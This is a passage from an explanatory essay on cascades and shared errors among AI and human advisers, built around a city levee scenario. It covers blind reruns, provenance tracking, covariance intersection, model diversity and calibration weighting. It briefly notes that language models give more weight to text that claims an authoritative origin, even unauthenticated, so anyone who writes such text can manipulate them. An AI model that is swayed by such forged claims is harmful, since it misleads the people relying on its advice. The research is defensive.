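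Hospitals offer a closer parallel to double counting. Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record. That record includes signs of what doctors already suspect, such as the tests they have ordered. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined one widely used model at the University of Michigan. The model seemed accurate over the whole hospital stay, but it was little better than chance on scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

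Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders the test, and the score then rises. A nurse who reads the high score as a second opinion would be counting the doctor's suspicion twice. Kamran and colleagues didn't show that this misled anyone, and the sequence includes only one AI system. But the software had taken a person's earlier judgement as input and returned it as what looks like new evidence, and a second program that read the score could not easily detect this.

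## How can cascades and shared errors be told apart and reduced?

Nine matching posts look the same whether the advisers copied one another, relied on one jammed gauge or each found real signs of danger. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that in general nobody can recover the cause from the posts alone. In the earlier example of two alarms, the correct probability of failure is 84.5% if the alarms are independent but 70% if one is a copy. A rule based only on the two alarms must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

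Comparing the wording of reports doesn't reliably show how many sources lie behind them. Bara tested a program that estimated the number of sources behind four reports by grouping those with similar explanations. Varying the style of the explanations changed its estimate by 1.4 sources, while raising the true number from one to four changed it by only 0.04.

### The blind rerun

An investigator can find the cause by running each adviser again on the same case, with the same private evidence but without the log. If the answers now differ, the advisers originally agreed because they had read one another's answers. If the advisers still agree and are wrong, either they share a source of error or the case itself misleads them all.

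*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to three small language models. Three copies of a model debated a question, and in a control run they reconsidered it for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages. Reading the messages raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, after twelve rounds they were equivalent to 1.70–2.10 independent voters without reading and 1.02–1.07 with it. The copies were not fully independent even in the control run, and reading removed nearly all the independence they had left.

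This example of how the test might work on the levee uses invented counts. On each of three nights, the levee failed after nine "hold" posts.

| Invented night | Blind "hold" (wrong) | Blind "evacuate" (right) | Advisers that were wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | River forecast, call triage, drone pictures | Reading the log |
| B | 9 | 0 | All | A common source |
| C | 3 | 6 | River forecast, pump analysis, traffic cameras | A jammed gauge, then reading the log |

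If the signals are independent and each has an accuracy of 0.7, a log in which all nine advisers are wrong has an average of 3.6 wrong blind answers, and fewer than 2% of such logs have seven or more. One night is therefore enough to distinguish a pure cascade from a signal that all nine share. Nights A and C each have three wrong blind answers, but on night C the three wrong advisers all take the water level from the same gauge. Three randomly distributed errors would fall on exactly those advisers once in 84 times, so a second such night would be nearly conclusive evidence that the errors come from the gauge.

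Finding out which cause is more common takes longer. If one cause accounts for 70% of the wrong logs, the investigator needs 15 of them for a 95% chance that most of them have that cause. If it accounts for only 60%, she needs about 65. Wrong logs may also accumulate slowly. With the earlier figures for rare emergencies (failure in 5% of cases, 38% of failures missed), it would take nearly 800 cases to collect 15 missed failures, so a city would have to use past floods from elsewhere or simulated ones.

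The city can look for a common source sooner by using ordinary cases. Nine independent advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 all agree in 4% of blind reruns, but with a common-source probability of 0.5 they agree in 52%. Three or more unanimous reruns out of ten would suggest a common source. Using that rule, the city would wrongly suspect a common source less than 1% of the time and miss this degree of overlap about 4% of the time. It must know how accurate its advisers are, though, because independent advisers that are right 95% of the time would all agree in 63% of reruns.

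Language models also vary from run to run, so the investigator should repeat the case several times both with and without the log. The model may also have changed since the flood. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) warn in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that a hosted model can change without notice, and recommend repeating such comparisons on archived cases at fixed intervals. People are harder to test, since a dispatcher can't forget the prompt she saw. If an adviser's answer differs with and without the log, reading the log affected the answer, but the adviser wasn't necessarily wrong to change it.

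### Collect blind answers first

A city that expects cascades can routinely have each adviser answer without seeing the others' answers, then have the officer or a program pool them. If the advisers' signals are independent, this cuts the error rate in the levee example from 25% to 10%, but it does not remove errors from a common source.

In *POIROT* (2026), after a team of language models failed at a task, its members voted on which of them had caused the failure, either independently or after reading everyone's self-assessment. Reading the self-assessments raised the share of unanimous votes in all nine tests, from 0–39% to 30–79%. On records from simulated trading teams, it also lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. Those records contained a conspicuous but harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from the future. Most of the self-assessments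 mentioned this feed.

On another set of tasks, reading advice raised one model's share of correct individual votes from 11% to 26%, but the accuracy of the group's vote fell by two points.

Software advisers can answer blind without adding delay. Nine advisers that each need 20 seconds take three minutes one after another, but 20 seconds if they all start at once. A second round, in which they discuss the first answers, adds time. If the city wants one, the officer should keep the first answers in view. When Batra and colleagues' agents started from a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time, so the discussion mostly removed evidence of the initial disagreement.

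### Keep the evidence and its origin with each message

An adviser cannot answer blind if it needs another's output, as a route planner needs the flood forecast. In that case, the forecast and everything built on it can list the readings they rely on, each with a time and an identifying number. Later advisers can then avoid counting the same reading twice, and they can see evidence that a one-word post would leave out, which makes a cascade less likely.

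To measure the benefit of tracking where estimates come from, Bara had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos. One method of combining the estimates treated them all as independent, and the other accounted for which memo each came from. With 32 estimates from a single memo, the first method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 26% of the time. The second method's intervals contained it at least 85% of the time for any number of estimates. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, both methods' intervals contained it 92.7% of the time, so tracking sources did not make the intervals less accurate when no estimates shared a memo.

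The rest of the shortfall arose because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. When Bara's intervals allowed for this correlation, they contained the true value 94–95% of the time. A record of sources alone would not have revealed this overlap in reading errors.

An instruction to count each source once can also discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, three from each, with every report 65% accurate. How much a second and third matching report should add depends on how closely reports from one source depend on each other:

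| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of a second matching report | Value of a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The unit is one independent report.)

Without special instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. When Shao and colleagues instructed them to use only the first report from each source, both did so, and their answers moved about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the correct probability when the reports were independent. The weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount. The instruction made its answers more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent.

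This result is encouraging about correct updating in the strongest models, but the test conditions were favorable. The prompt stated the accuracy and the degree of dependence, which a city seldom knows. The models also saw the reports themselves, so they didn't have to work out that a long run of one-word posts was mostly copying. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) proposes training models that miscount to leave an estimate unchanged when a report is only relayed, and to respond to new evidence the same way regardless of what was relayed before it.

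An adviser can't always correct double counting that it detects. When the river forecast reaches the call triage through both the sensor and pump analyses, the call triage must subtract the forecast's log-odds once, which it can do only if it has that value. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) derives the exact condition that a network of messages must meet for this correction to be possible, and gives examples of networks that fail it.

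The program that Xie and colleagues placed between agents to check individual claims took one to two minutes longer per usable result than self-review did, but the check seems worth the delay. In the same tests, a filter that judged whole messages kept 79% of final results free of the planted error, but only 11% of results were both free of it and usable.

Bara mentions a 2016 disaster-response system that tracked where its information came from, so the idea has a precedent in emergency work. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose also recording which evidence changed each agent's belief. But no record can rule out a common cause that nobody wrote down, such as cold weather that ices up two gauges listed as separate sources.

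### Fuse cautiously when the overlap is unknown

Engineers who combine sensor estimates without knowing how they overlap often use covariance intersection, a method that Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one quantity, with error variances P₁ and P₂, the method chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

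Here x is the combined estimate and P is its stated variance. The weights add up to one, so the formula never counts the same information twice.

Suppose two gauges each measure the river with a standard error of 2 decimetres, which is a variance of 4. Treating them as independent gives

1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P = 2

while the cautious rule gives

1/P = w/4 + (1 − w)/4 = 1/4, so P = 4

whatever the weight. If the gauges read 52 and 56 decimetres, both methods can report 54, but the cautious one doesn't claim that the second gauge made the answer more precise. The true variance of the average is 2(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the errors. At r = 0.5 it is 3, so the first method is overconfident and the second underconfident.

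*State Estimation* (2026) explains that the result is consistent for any w, meaning it doesn't understate the error, but pessimistic because the method treats the data as completely correlated. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the lost precision as a consequence of not knowing the correlation, and so a reason to measure it.

For a single number, the method can do no better than the more precise of the two estimates. The method is more useful when each estimate is more precise for a different quantity. Suppose one adviser estimates the river's level with a variance of 1 and its rate of rise with a variance of 4, and another has the reverse. Weighting them equally gives a variance of 1.6 for both quantities, compared with 0.8 if the advisers were independent.

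The same idea works for probabilities if the officer averages the log-odds. At even prior odds, nine alarms of 70% then give a combined probability of 70%, whereas independent alarms would justify 99.95%. This caution about the evidence can endanger people. If the city evacuated only above 80%, those nine alarms would never trigger an evacuation, even if they were independent.

The calculation takes almost no time and limits false confidence from copying or overlap, but it can't restore the evidence that a cascade hid or correct a bias that all the estimates share. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises engineers to keep comparing actual errors with stated ones. If nine gauges have errors with a correlation of 0.5 and the software treats them as independent, the average squared error will be five times the stated variance.

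### Use different data, models and sensors

A city can lower the common-source probability only by changing what its advisers rely on. How much this improves accuracy depends on whether the advisers read one another. Lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the accuracy of nine blind votes from 80% to 85%, but raises that of the last post in a shared log only from 73% to 74%. A city that buys more varied advisers therefore loses most of the benefit if it lets them all read the log.

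Groups of different models share fewer errors, though the benefit is modest. Tieman and Markou also compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions on all ten benchmarks, and more right ones on nine. On a set of hard science questions, wrong majorities fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong majorities fell most, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left 5.5 more questions undecided. An undecided vote may be useful to a duty officer, who then knows to look for more evidence.

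Counting brands can overstate how many independent opinions a group of AI advisers provides. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 models that interpret images, from eight families, were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, the group was wrong because related models outvoted the best one. Voting within each family first and then between families raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

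Diversity can also bring in weak advisers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that the best single model beat a vote of all 15, and concluded that reliability has to come from better models or better grounding in sources. For the levee, a second gauge may be worth more than a second model, because changing the model won't clear the driftwood from the first gauge. Extra systems don't delay a decision unless the officer has to wait for a slower adviser, but the city has to pay to buy and maintain them.

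### Bring in fresh outside evidence at set times

A new check can break a cascade and expose a shared error, provided that the evidence doesn't come through the same source. For example, a worker can read the painted scale on the river wall, or a dispatcher can call back the caller from Mill Road. Taking another reading from the jammed gauge doesn't help. The city should schedule checks in advance, because advisers agree during a cascade, and an officer who orders checks only when they disagree won't order one then.

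When two options start out equally likely, a reading that is right 90% of the time outweighs the full log of a cascade, which is right 75% of the time. If the reading and the log agree, they are right about 96% of the time, and if they conflict, the reading is still right about 75% of the time.

Telling advisers to think for themselves is no substitute for an independent check of the answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares six methods for making models less conformist across three datasets. The methods that made models better at resisting wrong peers also made them less likely to learn from correct ones. Models departed from the majority where they could check the answer independently. The peers in these tests followed a script and the questions weren't about emergencies, but the result supports setting up an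 independent check before adding another instruction.

The check lasts until the worker reaches the river or the caller answers. The advisers can keep working during it, so the check delays the decision only if the officer waits for the result.

### Weight advice by tested calibration

An adviser is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Past cases also show how accurate an adviser is, and the officer's software can weight its answer by the log-odds of that accuracy. An adviser that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The more accurate adviser therefore outweighs two of the less accurate ones, but not three.

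Advisers would probably respond to such scores. Batra and colleagues described a peer to three models as having a strong or poor record, and as a professor or a member of the public. The record changed all three models' preferences more than the status did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. But if advisers can see which of them scores best, they may all copy that one, as in the fashion-leader example. It is safer to keep the weights out of the log and apply them to blind answers.

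The weights should also come from the city's own tests. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave a message more weight because of its claimed origin even when nothing authenticated the claim, so anyone who could write the text could make it more influential by claiming an authoritative source.

Testing advisers one at a time doesn't reveal whether they fail together. Bugaud therefore took account of calibration and quality, and also gave less weight to models from large families. This method beat voting with calibration alone on all three sets of questions. The calculation causes no delay during a flood, but calibration for rare emergencies requires many past cases.

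| Remedy | Effect on cascades | Effect on shared errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind answers first | Prevents them | None | None if advisers work in parallel; a second round takes longer |
| Evidence and origin attached | Reveals evidence that one-word posts hide | Stops double counting of recorded sources | One to two minutes in Xie and colleagues' tests |
| Covariance intersection | Limits false confidence only | Limits false confidence but leaves shared bias | Almost none |
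| Different data, models and sensors | Little while advisers read the log | Reduces them | Waiting for the slowest adviser |
| Fresh outside evidence | Can break them | Can expose them if the source is separate | The time the check takes |
| Weights from tested calibration | Helps if applied to blind answers | Helps only if the weights allow for overlap | None during the emergency |

### What independence costs

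Reading others' advice often improves decisions. In the example with rare emergencies, nine advisers reading the log had a lower expected loss than one working alone. Batra and colleagues found that debate improved on a plain vote by about one percentage point for two of their three models. For the third, debate did better than reconsidering alone, which lowered accuracy. A city that isolated its advisers completely would stop them from correcting each other, and some couldn't do their jobs.

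Blind work can also cause delays if people have to do it or if it requires an extra round. In the rare-emergency example, nine blind answers halve the expected loss, from 0.28 to 0.14. If the delay matters only when the levee will fail and the advisers warn of it, the blind procedure is still better until the delay destroys about a third of the benefit of evacuating (0.14/(0.05 × 0.90) = 3.1 of the 9 units at stake). A half-hour delay may destroy far less than that on a slowly rising river, but a five-minute delay may destroy more if water is already coming through the levee.

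Krishnamurthy treats this as a problem of detecting a change as quickly as possible. Each agent either adds its evidence and incurs a penalty for delay, or stops and announces the change, with a penalty for announcing too early. Here too, the best time to stop depends on the public belief.

The officer doesn't have to wait for all nine advisers. At even odds and equal costs, a majority of the first three blind answers is right 78% of the time, and a majority of the first five is right 84% of the time. If the signals are independent, three blind answers are therefore better than any number of one-word posts from advisers that read the log.
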